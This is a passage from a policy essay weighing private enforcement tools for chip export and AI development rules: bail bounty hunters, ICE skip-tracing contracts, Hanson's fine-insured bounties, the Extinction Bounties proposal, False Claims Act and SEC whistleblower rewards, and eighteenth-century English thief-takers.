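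Judges don't assign these kinds of release at random, so a simple comparison could mislead. Helland and Tabarrok therefore estimated each defendant's chance of getting each kind from the charge, his record, age and sex, and the county and year. They then paired defendants who had nearly the same estimated chances but got different kinds of release. Any remaining difference between the two groups should come from the release itself, as long as nothing important is missing from the records.

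| Kind of release | Defendants | Missed a hearing | Of those, still missing after a year | Effect of a surety bond on missed hearings, matched defendants | Effect of a surety bond on still being missing, matched defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own recognizance | 20,944 | 26% | 32% | −7.3 points | −17 points |
| Deposit | 3,605 | 21% | 33% | −3.9 points | −15.5 points |
| Cash | 2,482 | 20% | 40% | +1.7 points (not significant) | −25.6 points |
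| Surety bond | 9,198 | 17% | 21% | – | – |

Defendants with a bail agent were 28 per cent less likely to miss a hearing than similar defendants released on their own recognizance. Those who missed one were 53 per cent less likely to still be missing a year later. The difference in recapture rates appeared within a week.

The most informative comparison is with defendants who put up their own cash bail. They attended court about as reliably as those with a bail agent, so having money at stake seems to be enough to get people to court. But cash-bail defendants who fled were much harder to find, because only the police were looking for them. Bounty hunters therefore seem to matter mainly after a defendant has fled.

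#### Did the agents just choose better clients?

Bail agents can turn down anyone who seems likely to flee, and they may know things about a client that aren't in the court records. Helland and Tabarrok themselves cite a study of New Haven, Connecticut, in which agents appeared to assess flight risk more accurately than judges did.

They give several answers to the objection that bail agents pick more reliable defendants. Judges release the safest defendants on their own recognizance, which leaves agents with a riskier group to choose from. Defendants who were rearrested for a new crime while on release also missed hearings 43 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for the rest. If agents were picking more reliable people, their clients should therefore have had fewer rearrests than similar defendants without an agent, and they did not. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because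 a man with a large local family is a good risk for a bail agent if he is unlikely to leave town, even if he is quite likely to commit another crime.

Another test uses defendants who were arrested again after judges had released them on their own recognizance. If such a defendant got a surety bond for the second arrest, the bail agent's efforts would also bring him back for the first case. Of the 191 whom judges again released on their own recognizance, about 8 per cent became fugitives in the first case, compared with two of the 134 released on a surety bond (1.5 per cent). The surety-bond rate rests on very few fugitives, and agents had still chosen which defendants to accept.

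Helland and Tabarrok also matched defendants in states that ban commercial bail with defendants on surety bonds elsewhere. Missed hearings were about 6 to 8 percentage points more common without the bond, and the gaps in recapture were at least as large as before for two of the three kinds of release. Selection could plausibly explain part of the seven-point difference in missed hearings, but it is a much less plausible explanation for why half as many runaways on surety bonds stayed missing.

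However, the police were not trying very hard. California had more than 2.5 million unserved arrest warrants in 1998, and Cincinnati has had more than 100,000 just for missed court dates. So the study compares people who lose money if they don't find a fugitive with police forces that had mostly stopped looking. A well-funded warrant squad might have done as well as the bounty hunters. The comparison is still useful for chip controls, because the public agency there has also been short of staff.

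#### Who pays for the better results

A defendant who attends every hearing still loses his $2,000 fee, even if the court acquits him. Defendants who can't afford a fee stay in jail. The study compares only released defendants, so its results leave out the harm to those who stayed in jail. Helland and Tabarrok also didn't count mistaken entries or injuries. They say they can't decide how to weigh missed hearings against jailing unconvicted people.

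Critics in the *New York Times* article also complained that bond companies have every incentive to collude with lawyers, police, jail officials and even judges to keep bail high. Such collusion would be a form of capture, and AI monitors might similarly lobby for larger mandatory bonds. But an Oregon prosecutor told the newspaper that failures to appear in court had "skyrocketed" after the state got rid of commercial bonds.

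### Paying firms to find immigrants

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that deports people, now hires private firms for skip tracing, which means finding people who have moved or gone into hiding. The firms are paid partly by results, and news reports often call them bounty hunters.

ICE first asked in October 2025 for firms that could take 10,000 names at a time, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*. The proposed bonuses included one for getting an address right on the first try and another for finding 90 per cent of the people on a list by a deadline (Latin Post, *New ICE Plan Would Incentivize Private Bounty Hunters to Locate Immigrants*, 2025).

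By November the plan had grown to about 1.5 million cases, with some 50,000 a month for each firm and contracts worth between $7.5 million and $281.25 million, according to HigherGov's *Skip Tracing Services* (2025). Firms get a fixed price per case plus bonuses for speed and accuracy, and they propose their own bonus rates, according to Reader Supported News' *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms*. The Intercept (2025) found that ICE had hired ten contractors by December. One was the prison company Geo Group, which has a two-year contract worth $121 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Bounty Hunting Aided by Geo Group’s Surveillance Work* (2026). In August 2026 ICE reportedly placed another $57.1 million of orders with 14 companies, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project says these contracts also pay bonuses based on how many people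 a firm locates.

The fixed price is somewhat like a retainer, and the bonuses are like a bounty. Unlike bail agents, who seize people themselves, the firms search databases, visit and photograph addresses, and report to ICE, which makes the arrests.

Payments to local police look more like pure bounties. The advocacy group FWD.us analyzed an ICE ledger and found that ICE had paid, or at least earmarked, more than $170 million for local agencies' "successful location" of immigrants on its lists, according to The Marshall Project (2026).

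A government that wanted firms to check on exported chips could copy the mix of fixed price and bonus. It could give each firm a list of past shipments, pay for every shipment the firm traced, and add a bonus if the firm proved where the chips had gone. It would still need to recheck a sample to confirm that the firms had looked.

### Insuring everyone against the fine

Bail agents both prevent breaches and chase the people who commit them. Hanson would give these jobs to different companies, in a system called fine-insured bounties. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* he proposes it as a replacement for most criminal law enforcement. The particular combination is his, but he says the idea isn't especially original, and Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* traces parts of it to earlier proposals for making offenders pay their victims.

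Under a system of fine-insured bounties, everyone would have to carry insurance covering at least a few million dollars in fines. Almost every crime would carry a fine, which the insurer would pay if the offender couldn't. Competing bounty hunters would gather evidence, take offenders to court and collect a bounty for each conviction. The state would still define the crimes, run the courts, and set the fines and bounties. Going without insurance would be the one crime that needed some other punishment.

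The size of the fine tells insurers how hard to work at preventing a crime, and the size of the bounty tells hunters how hard to look for it. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson suggests setting the fine at roughly:

fine = harm from one more violation ÷ chance of catching it + cost of enforcement

Insurance matters because few people could pay such fines themselves. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, where the fine could not exceed $200,000, deterring 900 of them required a *p* of 0.45, which cost $18 million. It also required a bounty of twice the fine, which would have made staged violations profitable.

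Suppose insurance raises the fine to $1 million. A *p* of 0.09 gives the same expected fine of $90,000 and costs only $3.6 million. The 100 remaining violators produce nine convictions. Hunters still need $400,000 per conviction to break even, but this is now well below the fine, so nobody gains by arranging a violation. The state keeps the remaining $5.4 million in fines.

#### What the insurer knows

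This result depends on each firm's premium reflecting its own behaviour. If insurers can't tell which firms are likely to break the rule, they have to charge every firm the same premium, whether or not it breaks the rule. All 1,000 firms would then break it. With *p* still at 0.09, hunters would convict 90 of them, and each firm's share of the $90 million in fines would be $90,000. One of Hanson's readers made a similar objection, asking why anyone would try to reduce claims if premiums simply covered them.

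In *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson argues that insurers would watch their clients and write contracts that punish them for offending. He says people could lower their premiums by agreeing to curfews, ankle bracelets or having their emails read, or by accepting prison, exile or even torture if convicted. Groups of friends could agree to share the punishment if one of them offended. Poor people with criminal records might have to work in an isolated camp to get insurance, although Hanson would allow the state to subsidise their premiums.

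A more serious problem, which another reader pointed out, is that an insurer loses money when a court convicts its client, not when the client commits a crime. If bounty hunters can demand the insurer's records, it has good reason not to keep any, and the cheapest way to avoid a fine may be to help the client hide the evidence. Limiting hunters' access to those records would make insurers more willing to monitor their clients, but it would deprive hunters of their best source of evidence.

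Supporters compare the system to aviation insurance. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* cites a 1968 paper by G. I. Whitehead Jr. on how insurers pressed airlines to improve safety. But an airline can't hide a crash, and its insurer has to pay even if nobody proves that the airline broke a rule. If a company trains an AI model in secret, its insurer may never have to pay anything.

*The Forward* also contains a short story that illustrates the problem. An insurer buys photographs and an invoice suggesting that a company has built a dangerous plant on the cheap. The evidence is too weak to win a case, so the insurer tells only a client who is thinking of working there. After other insurers refuse to cover the company's new recruits on normal terms, the company goes bankrupt. The insurer's executives are then rumoured to have secretly sold the evidence to the company's founder for much more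 than they paid. The story seems to be meant as an example of the system working well, and the insurer did help to stop the plant. But it also kept evidence from the authorities, and its executives may have profited by selling that evidence to the suspect.

### Using the system against AI development

Extinction Bounties proposes applying Hanson's system only to research that might end civilisation, with AI as its main example. It argues that the full version is too powerful for ordinary crimes, where discretion and occasional warnings are "a feature, not a bug". By the same reasoning, the system would be a poor fit for a paperwork error in a chip export.

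The 2025 version would fine people who train AI models more powerful than existing ones. According to Extinction Bounties' *The Goal*, a lab needs money, specialised chips and many skilled employees, all of which leave traces a hunter could follow. Any employee could collect a "life-changing" reward by reporting the others. Insurers would audit the labs, and a lab that lost its insurance would attract hunters. The author hopes that software developers would "pause or perish".

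#### Hunters who sell their silence

In Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a bounty hunter finds a secret AI project that could bring a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty. The lab offers the hunter $15 million to stay silent. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the penalties for bribery would have to total at least $400 million to deter this deal if the authorities caught one such deal in ten.

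Hanson expects fines to be much larger than bounties, which leaves plenty of room for a violator to pay a hunter not to report. But he thinks such deals would be hard to make, partly because of rival hunters and repeated demands for money. A supposed blackmailer might also have no evidence and be recording the conversation to get some. He concludes that hunters would get much less than the fine on average.

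When the fine is more than about three times the bounty, he would ban such deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. He admits that a hunter who sees that someone is about to commit a crime could then not sell the insurer a warning, and might instead wait for the crime and collect the bounty. That is a serious drawback for AI, where the aim is to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

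*The Goal* proposes instead that the first person to expose a violation receive the entire bounty, paid from the fines. If the bounty equals the fine, the lab gains nothing by offering that person more to stay quiet. But an offender could turn himself in and collect his own fine. Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* accepts that this can make sense "once". Hanson would pay no bounty and charge a lower fine when an offender confesses quickly.

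#### False accusations

*The Catches* responds to fears of false accusation by pointing out that hunters earn nothing without a conviction. This discourages hopeless cases, but not cases against innocent people whom a court might convict. Hanson adds that hunters would be liable for any harm they caused, that faking evidence would be a serious crime, and that a defendant's insurer could afford a proper defence. Having an insurer pay for the defence is an improvement on a system in which a poor defendant faces a rich prosecutor.

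But Hanson also suggests that courts might do without juries and accept weaker proof if people trusted competing hunters more than the police. Those changes would undermine the protection that payment on conviction is supposed to give. They would be especially risky for AI, where judges would have to decide technical questions about what a model could do.

#### Fines that nobody can insure

Hanson's formula gives absurd results for human extinction. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values a life at $10 million and counts 8.2 billion people. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone then does expected harm of:

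$10 million × 8.2 billion ÷ 1 million = $82 billion

Counting future generations would make the fine larger, as would dividing by the chance of catching the project. The author agrees that no person or company could pay it, and suggests about $1 million instead. He argues that clever people have other careers open to them and won't choose one that is likely to bankrupt them within weeks.

That is plausible for an individual researcher but not for a company that expects to earn billions. The author proposes letting hunters claim the fine repeatedly, perhaps once per person per day. A lab with 1,000 employees would then owe $1 billion a day, again more than any insurer would cover. The smaller fine also gives up the main attraction of Hanson's system, that insurers would weigh a project's harm against its benefits. They would instead weigh the benefits against a fine set at whatever level seemed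 frightening enough.

If an offender can't pay, Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes jail, possibly with remote work to pay off the debt. Jail may deter the researcher, but it doesn't pay the hunter. Hanson avoids this problem by making insurance compulsory. Extinction Bounties describes that as excessive for the whole population and leaves open whether software engineers should need it, although it predicts that careful people would buy cover anyway. They probably would, but the people hunters most need to find would not.

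Insurance would not work against a foreign government's laboratory either, because a government that rejects the fine has no reason to buy the policy. This undercuts the website's claim that guaranteed payment by insurers would stop "state actors" from using sovereign immunity to escape fines.

#### Frightening lawful researchers

*The Catches* says that perhaps the biggest concern is that large fines for poorly defined violations would chill useful research, particularly work on AI safety. *The Goal* proposes this combination. It says the details of what counts as a violation "probably should" stay "a little fuzzy". Existing models would be allowed, but training a more powerful one probably would not.

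A vague rule would be a poor basis for bounties, though it may be useful to someone who wants all AI developers to stop. Hunters would bring test cases to find the rule's boundary, and lawful researchers would have to pay insurers to defend them against these cases. Safety researchers would be among the first to worry, because they sometimes train models with dangerous tendencies to study them. Extinction Bounties elsewhere promises a "precise scope", and the proposal would need one before any insurer could calculate a premium.

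### Why finding a fugitive is easier than finding a violation

When a defendant misses a hearing, the court records the breach that day. The bail agent already knows who is missing and how much his return is worth, and has his photograph and a relative's address. ICE's contractors also start with a list of names. A private monitor of AI rules has to discover that a violation has happened before looking for the violator.

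A missed hearing is almost certain to be noticed. Helland and Tabarrok's results concern what happens after that, so they can't show that bounty hunters would be good at discovering violations that nobody has recorded. A higher bounty can pay for more searching, but a monitor who doesn't know which of a thousand data centres has a forbidden customer may search for a long time without earning anything.

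A bail agent can also undo the breach by bringing the defendant back, but a monitor who traces smuggled chips to China usually can't get them back.

Governments could make chip controls more like bail by requiring regular inspections, which would serve as court dates. As a condition of sale, the buyer would have to find a guarantor to post a bond, and would have to show the chips to an inspector every few months. If some were missing, the guarantor would have, say, 120 days to find them before it lost its bond. Missing chips would be recorded as a breach by a known buyer, and the guarantor would have a reason to refuse suspicious buyers. The buyer could also consent to inspections in the contract, much as a defendant accepts the agent's conditions when he signs for bail.

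Few guarantors would bond the $100 million shipment to Malaysia without substantial collateral. That requirement would keep out resellers with no assets, but also some honest small firms. It would do nothing about remote access, which doesn't require moving any chips.

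## Rewards for information and suits on the government's behalf

A clerk who typed false shipping papers may already know about a violation that a private monitor could search data centres for months without finding. American law pays insiders in two main ways. The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the federal government, lets them sue on the government's behalf in what are called qui tam suits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewards tips about violations of investment law.

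### Suing for the government

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and greatly strengthened it in 1986, as Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) recount in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. A violator now owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees, suppliers, customers and shareholders can all bring qui tam suits, which are filed on the government's behalf. The person who sues is called the relator.

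Judge Branch (2026) describes the procedure in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. The relator files the complaint under seal, and the court keeps it secret for at least sixty days while the government investigates. The government can then intervene and take over the case, or decline and let the relator continue alone. If it declines, it can still intervene later for a good reason. Once it has intervened, it can ask the court to dismiss the suit over the relator's objections, and the court must agree in "all but the most exceptional cases".

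A relator also needs the government's consent to settle or drop the case. This makes side payments difficult once a suit has been filed, although a violator can still pay an employee not to file one.

The relator gets 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government intervenes and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't (Leder-Luis, 2023, *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*). If a hospital overbills the government by $10 million and has to repay triple, the relator would get $4.5 million to $7.5 million with the government's help, or $7.5 million to $9 million without it. The higher share compensates the relator for funding the case and risking a loss.

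Penalties for each false claim can add up to much more than the loss. A court ordered the drug company Janssen to pay $360 million in triple damages, which implies a loss of $120 million. The court added $1.28 billion in penalties for nearly 160,000 false claims, or about $8,000 each, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). Janssen has appealed.

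Only the first relator to file can pursue a particular fraud. Courts also normally dismiss suits based on allegations that are already public, unless the relator was an original source of the information. An outside monitor who built a case from news reports might therefore earn nothing. Relators tend to be insiders. Of the 26 relators interviewed for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, 22 had worked for the company they sued.

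The Act would not usually cover compute diversion, because a reseller who sends chips to China takes no money from the government. Congress would have to pass a new law to allow qui tam suits against chip smugglers.

### Informing the SEC

The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The award is 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, the same range that the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* proposes for chip whistleblowers. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that "original" information can come from someone's own analysis as well as inside knowledge, so an outsider can qualify. Someone who waits until the SEC asks for the information normally does not qualify.

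Within the 10 to 30 per cent range, the SEC pays more for significant information, for help during the investigation and for reporting the problem to the employer's compliance staff. It pays less to people who took part in the violation, unreasonably delayed reporting it or interfered with their employer's internal investigation. If the largest possible award is no more than about $5 million and the whistleblower did none of these things, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30 per cent.

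The awards come from the penalties that violators pay. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower identified important witnesses and documents and saved investigators a lot of time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money. A chip whistleblower whose employer had no American assets would have the same problem.

| | False Claims Act qui tam suits | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | The relator | The SEC |
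| Share of the recovery | 15–30% | 10–30% |
| Filings in fiscal 2025 | 1,297 suits | About 27,000 tips |
| Result in fiscal 2025 | More than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments | More than $60 million in awards to 48 people |

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that qui tam cases produced more than three-quarters of that total and that the number of new qui tam suits was about a third higher than the previous record, set in 2024. The government opened only 401 investigations of its own.

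The $6.8 billion total overstates what the government received because, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, it includes judgments under appeal, such as the one against Janssen. The National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) reports that relators received less money than before. In 2018, relators' suits recovered $2.1 billion, and relators received $301 million.

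### Who discovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined who had exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19 per cent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 per cent, auditors and the media 14 per cent each, and the SEC only 6 per cent. For frauds against the government, where the False Claims Act offers a reward, Dyck and colleagues found that money increased detection without increasing frivolous suits.

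A later version covers 216 cases, of which employees found 17 per cent, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud* (2010). Short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, found another 14.5 per cent. So outsiders can also discover fraud if they can make money from it. But short sellers can study the accounts that public companies must publish, and a small reseller in Malaysia publishes nothing comparable.

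The study can't show how many frauds went undiscovered. Employees exposed fewer than a fifth of the known cases, so a government that relied on them alone would miss many frauds.

### How much fraud the suits prevent

Leder-Luis estimated how much fraud qui tam suits deter in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. He studied four types of fraud that relators had exposed in dozens of suits against hundreds of defendants. Using Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016, he compared spending on each type with spending on similar care that the suits did not affect.

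Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits by combining data on other kinds of care where spending had followed a similar path, even if in different years. A simple comparison would not have worked because spending on the fraudulent claims had often grown in unusual ways. He counted the gap between estimated and actual spending as deterrence, after subtracting any extra spending on substitute treatments.

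By this estimate, the suits saved Medicare $18.9 billion in the five years after whistleblowers filed them, about ten times the $1.9 billion in settlements. Federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on all whistleblower suits in 2018. Rewards cost more, totaling $4.29 billion since 1986 according to Leder-Luis, and more than $7 billion by 2018 according to Dey and colleagues. The estimated savings from these four types of fraud exceed either figure.

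However, nearly all the savings came from one of the four types, "outlier payments", the extra money that Medicare pays hospitals for unusually expensive patients. These account for $17.46 billion of the savings and $923 million of the settlements, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025). The other three types together saved about $1.4 billion and produced settlements of about $1 billion, which is still a good return but a much smaller one.

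Leder-Luis also chose some of the largest successful cases, so an ordinary suit probably deters much less. He left out any effect on types of fraud that the relators had not identified, which could make his estimates too low.

Suits may also be a poor substitute for checking claims before paying them. *Ambulance Taxis*, by Eliason, League and colleagues, examines the $7.7 billion that Medicare spent on regular ambulance rides to dialysis clinics between 2003 and 2017, often for patients who did not qualify. Requiring approval in advance reduced this spending much more than lawsuits did. Export licences also require advance approval, but a smuggler can lie on the application or never apply. Rewards are therefore most useful for finding people who have already evaded the licence system.

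### Whether larger rewards bring better cases

Dey and colleagues studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court decisions in that period increased what relators could expect to earn, but only in the parts of the country those courts covered. This let them compare districts where rewards had risen with districts where they had not.

The number of suits rose by 6.9 per cent where rewards increased. The Justice Department also investigated those suits for 36.5 per cent longer. The percentage of suits it joined rose by 3.2 per cent, and the percentage that were settled rose by 3 per cent. Dey and colleagues interpret the longer investigations as a sign that relators brought better information. Overwork at the department could also explain the longer investigations, but not the rise in the percentage of suits it joined.

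In court filings examined in the same study, more than a third of the employee whistleblowers said that the company had fired them, and only 21 per cent reported no retaliation. Dey and colleagues also matched as many as 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. In the long run, the whistleblowers' income was about $6,500 a year lower than their coworkers'.

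The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than twenty years. But the study estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so it could have missed the losses of people who lost their jobs but did not move. A whistleblower who loses the case may also lose a job and receive nothing, a large risk that the average does not show.

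### Objections to the rewards

Critics say that rewards encourage weak suits. A relator can't appear in court without a lawyer, and the lawyer usually works for a share of the winnings, so both have to think the case is worth bringing. In a simplified version of Leder-Luis's model, they will sue if:

*π* × *s* × *R* > *C*

Here *π* is the chance of winning, *s* is the relator's share, *R* is the expected recovery and *C* is what the case costs the relator and the lawyer. With a recovery of $10 million, a share of 30 per cent and costs of $500,000, the relator and lawyer gain on average from suing even with only a one-in-five chance of winning. They don't count the costs to the court or to an innocent defendant, so they may bring suits that do more harm than good.

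The same calculation discourages good suits over small sums. With a recovery of $1 million, the relator and lawyer would lose money even if they were certain to win. Lawyers would also turn down a strong case against a chip smuggler who could not pay.

Dey and colleagues' results suggest that larger rewards do not mainly attract weak suits. The best evidence is the increase in the share of suits that the government joined, since its lawyers had seen the relators' information and had less reason to support a weak case than a company has to settle one. The increase in settlements is weaker evidence, because a company facing triple damages and thousands of separate penalties may settle a case it would probably win.

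#### Waiting for the reward to grow

A relator's reward grows with the amount of fraud that has already happened. Suppose a company cheats the government of $1 million a year, and an employee who reports it gets 20 per cent of the triple damages. She would earn $600,000 by reporting after one year and $1.8 million by waiting for three.

Waiting to report is risky because another employee may file first and take the whole reward. The SEC also reduces awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. Neither deterrent works well if only one person knows about the violation and can plausibly claim to have discovered it recently. None of the three main studies measures how often people wait. Delay would be a bigger problem for chip controls than for Medicare, because a company can repay money three times over but can't easily bring chips back from China.

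#### Going straight to the government

Companies complain that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal compliance systems. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) proposes limiting relators to 10 per cent of the recovery if they sue without first using those systems. It also proposes capping every award at $15 million, and says this cap would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases of the previous 25 years.

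Dey and colleagues found no fall in the percentage of relators who complained internally before suing. According to the relators, companies usually ignored these complaints, opening an internal investigation in only 6 per cent of cases and trying to cover up the problem in 10 per cent. These figures come from people who ended up suing, so they leave out complaints that companies resolved properly. The SEC's practice of paying more to whistleblowers who report internally seems better than requiring them to do so, since a smuggler warned by an employee may have time to destroy the evidence.

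A $15 million cap on rewards would still be about a hundred times what the average relator can expect. Few employees would keep quiet because of it, but their lawyers might spend less time on the largest and most complicated frauds. The cap would also lower the price of buying an employee's silence in those cases.

### Whether private people may sue for the state

In 2019, a doctor named Clarissa Zafirov accused her employer of sending false diagnosis codes to Medicare to get higher payments. The government declined to take over her suit. After several years of litigation, the defendants argued that the Constitution does not allow qui tam suits. Their side called relators "self-appointed, unaccountable bounty hunters" in the appeals court, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

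The defendants relied on three clauses of Article II of the Constitution, which deals with the President. The Appointments Clause controls how the government chooses its officers, and nobody appoints relators. The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the President, and the defendants said that suing on behalf of the United States is an executive power. The Take Care Clause requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which they said the President cannot do without enough control over relators.

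A federal judge in Florida accepted the Appointments Clause argument in 2024 and dismissed Zafirov's suit. On 1 September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that decision. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer must hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority. Judge Branch concluded that a relator's position is not continuing because it ends with the case, pays a single share of the recovery instead of regular public money, and cannot be taken over by a replacement if the relator gives up. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority.

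The court sent the Vesting and Take Care arguments back to the Florida judge. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) predicts that these arguments will reach the Supreme Court soon. Three justices have expressed doubts about qui tam suits, but the Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026. Janssen has raised the same arguments in its appeal, where the Washington Legal Foundation's *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products* (2025) argues that only an executive answerable to the people may enforce federal law. The appeals court heard that case in March and then sent it to mediation. Another challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit. For now, relators can still sue, and the Justice Department defends their right to.

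Licensed AI monitors with the power to sue might have a weaker case than Zafirov. A monitor's role would look more like a continuing position if it held a licence for years, received a retainer from public funds and handed over its inspections to a successor if it lost the licence. A retainer might therefore fund monitoring when there are no violations to find, but make the monitor's power to sue harder to defend in court. Congress could reduce this risk by letting monitors report violations but not sue, as in the SEC's programme.

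### What government screening prevents and what it delays

The government screens these suits and can stop one even after letting it proceed. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported problems to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. She then sued under the False Claims Act. The government first declined to intervene, but later stepped in and asked the court to dismiss her suit.

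In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, Judge Willett (2026) upheld the dismissal of Jackson's suit on 13 November. The government had said that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence. A private bounty hunter would have had little reason to consider public-health policy or the burden on agencies.

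The government's power to stop suits brought on its behalf protects defendants from some bad ones, but it also lets officials block those that embarrass them. The government had bought Pfizer's vaccine and supported its use, so it was not a neutral judge of Jackson's claims. Similarly, officials who depend on an AI company for military work might not want a monitor to sue it.

Screening also takes time, and the SEC has to do much more of it than a court that receives qui tam suits. Sending a tip takes almost no effort, whereas a relator needs a lawyer willing to invest in the case. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* models how qui tam suits can keep good information from getting lost among bad tips.

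More tips can lead an agency to catch fewer violators. Suppose an agency receives 500 tips a year, of which 50 are true, and has the staff to investigate 100. If it can't tell in advance which are true, it will find about ten violations. If a higher reward brings in 1,000 tips, of which 60 are true, the same staff will find about six. The agency can avoid this by sorting tips well or hiring more investigators, but both cost money before any penalties come in.

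The SEC's staff fell by 17 per cent during fiscal 2025, and its whistleblower awards fell from $255 million to about $60 million, according to Outten & Golden (2026). Awards vary from year to year and often relate to old cases, so the staff cuts may not explain the drop. But whistleblowers can't earn awards unless the SEC has enough staff to bring cases.

The False Claims Act partly avoids this bottleneck by letting relators continue when the government declines to help, but private suits can still take up public enforcers' time. In *Privatizing Plaintiffs*, Nguyen and Perez (2018) studied fraud against Medicaid, the state-run health programme for people with low incomes. Where states gave private citizens stronger incentives to sue, cases took longer and state agencies filed fewer suits, while the quality of cases did not change. Private suits may therefore have replaced some public ones.

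A reward programme for chip whistleblowers would send its tips to BIS, whose agents already have heavy caseloads. The programme would need either some of the new agents BIS has requested or a right for whistleblowers to sue when BIS does not act. Such suits would be risky in smuggling cases, because a public trial could reveal how the government tracks chips.

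## False, trivial and manufactured cases

Paying for each violation can produce four kinds of bad case. A monitor could accuse the Malaysian reseller, for example, of smuggling when it had sold every server lawfully. He could get a friend to pose as a Chinese buyer and talk it into an illegal sale. He could notice one illegal shipment and keep quiet until there had been ten. Or he could file a thousand claims about wrong postcodes on its export forms. These cases need different remedies. Fining monitors for false accusations would not deter the postcode claims, because those claims are true.

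### England's thief-takers

In 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and secured his conviction. It later extended the offer to burglars and counterfeiters, among others. For most of the period from 1720 to 1752, the Crown paid another £100 for convictions for robbery in or near London. One conviction could then bring in £140, at a time when an artisan's family spent about £40 a year. Judges typically divided a reward among seven people, including victims, constables and witnesses, according to *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022).

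The rewards enriched the thief-takers, businessmen who dealt with both thieves and their victims. Jonathan Wild, the most active of them, ran a London office where people paid to get their stolen property back. He also had as many as 150 thieves prosecuted between 1714 and 1724. He had probably organised many of the thefts himself, according to History Today's *Execution of the Thief-Taker General*. Wild could therefore profit twice from the same thief, by selling back what the man had stolen and later turning him in. The authorities hanged Wild in 1725.

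Stephen McDaniel's gang manufactured robberies to collect rewards. In 1754 it got Joshua Kidden, an innocent man, hanged for robbing a woman who was the gang's accomplice. Later that year a gang member recruited two young men to rob someone near Deptford. The victim and the thief-takers who arrested the robbers also belonged to the gang. The two young men did take part in a robbery, but nobody would have planned it without the reward. Joseph Cox, the constable who exposed the scheme, described it in a pamphlet in 1756.

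Landes and Posner's argument that framing people is normally a poor investment, because false claims are hard to prove, doesn't help much when the accuser can create the evidence. The gang supplied the victim, the witnesses and the arrest, and a staged chip sale would leave genuine invoices and shipping records. A state could refuse to pay for any violation that the monitor or his associates had helped to cause, but officials would then have to investigate the buyer as well as the seller. A monitor who tricks an AI model into giving a forbidden answer raises a similar problem.

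#### Turning thefts into robberies

Clayton and Shoemaker think historians have focused too much on corrupt thief-takers and too little on how the rewards affected ordinary cases. Over two-thirds more people were tried for highway robbery at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, when the £100 reward was available than in comparable periods when it wasn't. Some of the increase may be due to more robberies, since the Crown offered the reward when it thought robbery was rising.

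Juries often convicted a thief of a lesser offence to save him from the gallows, but then nobody got a reward. Between 1720 and 1751, they found 52.8 per cent of accused highway robbers guilty of the full offence, compared with 32.6 per cent of all defendants. Yet the overall conviction rate for the crimes that carried rewards, including convictions on lesser charges, was not unusually high. The rewards therefore seem to have affected which offence people were convicted of more than whether they were convicted. Witnesses had a reason to insist on the full charge, and some may have exaggerated the violence. John Townshend, an experienced police officer, told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that officers could "turn the scale" when the evidence was balanced. A chip monitor would have the same reason to describe a careless mistake on a form as a deliberate lie.

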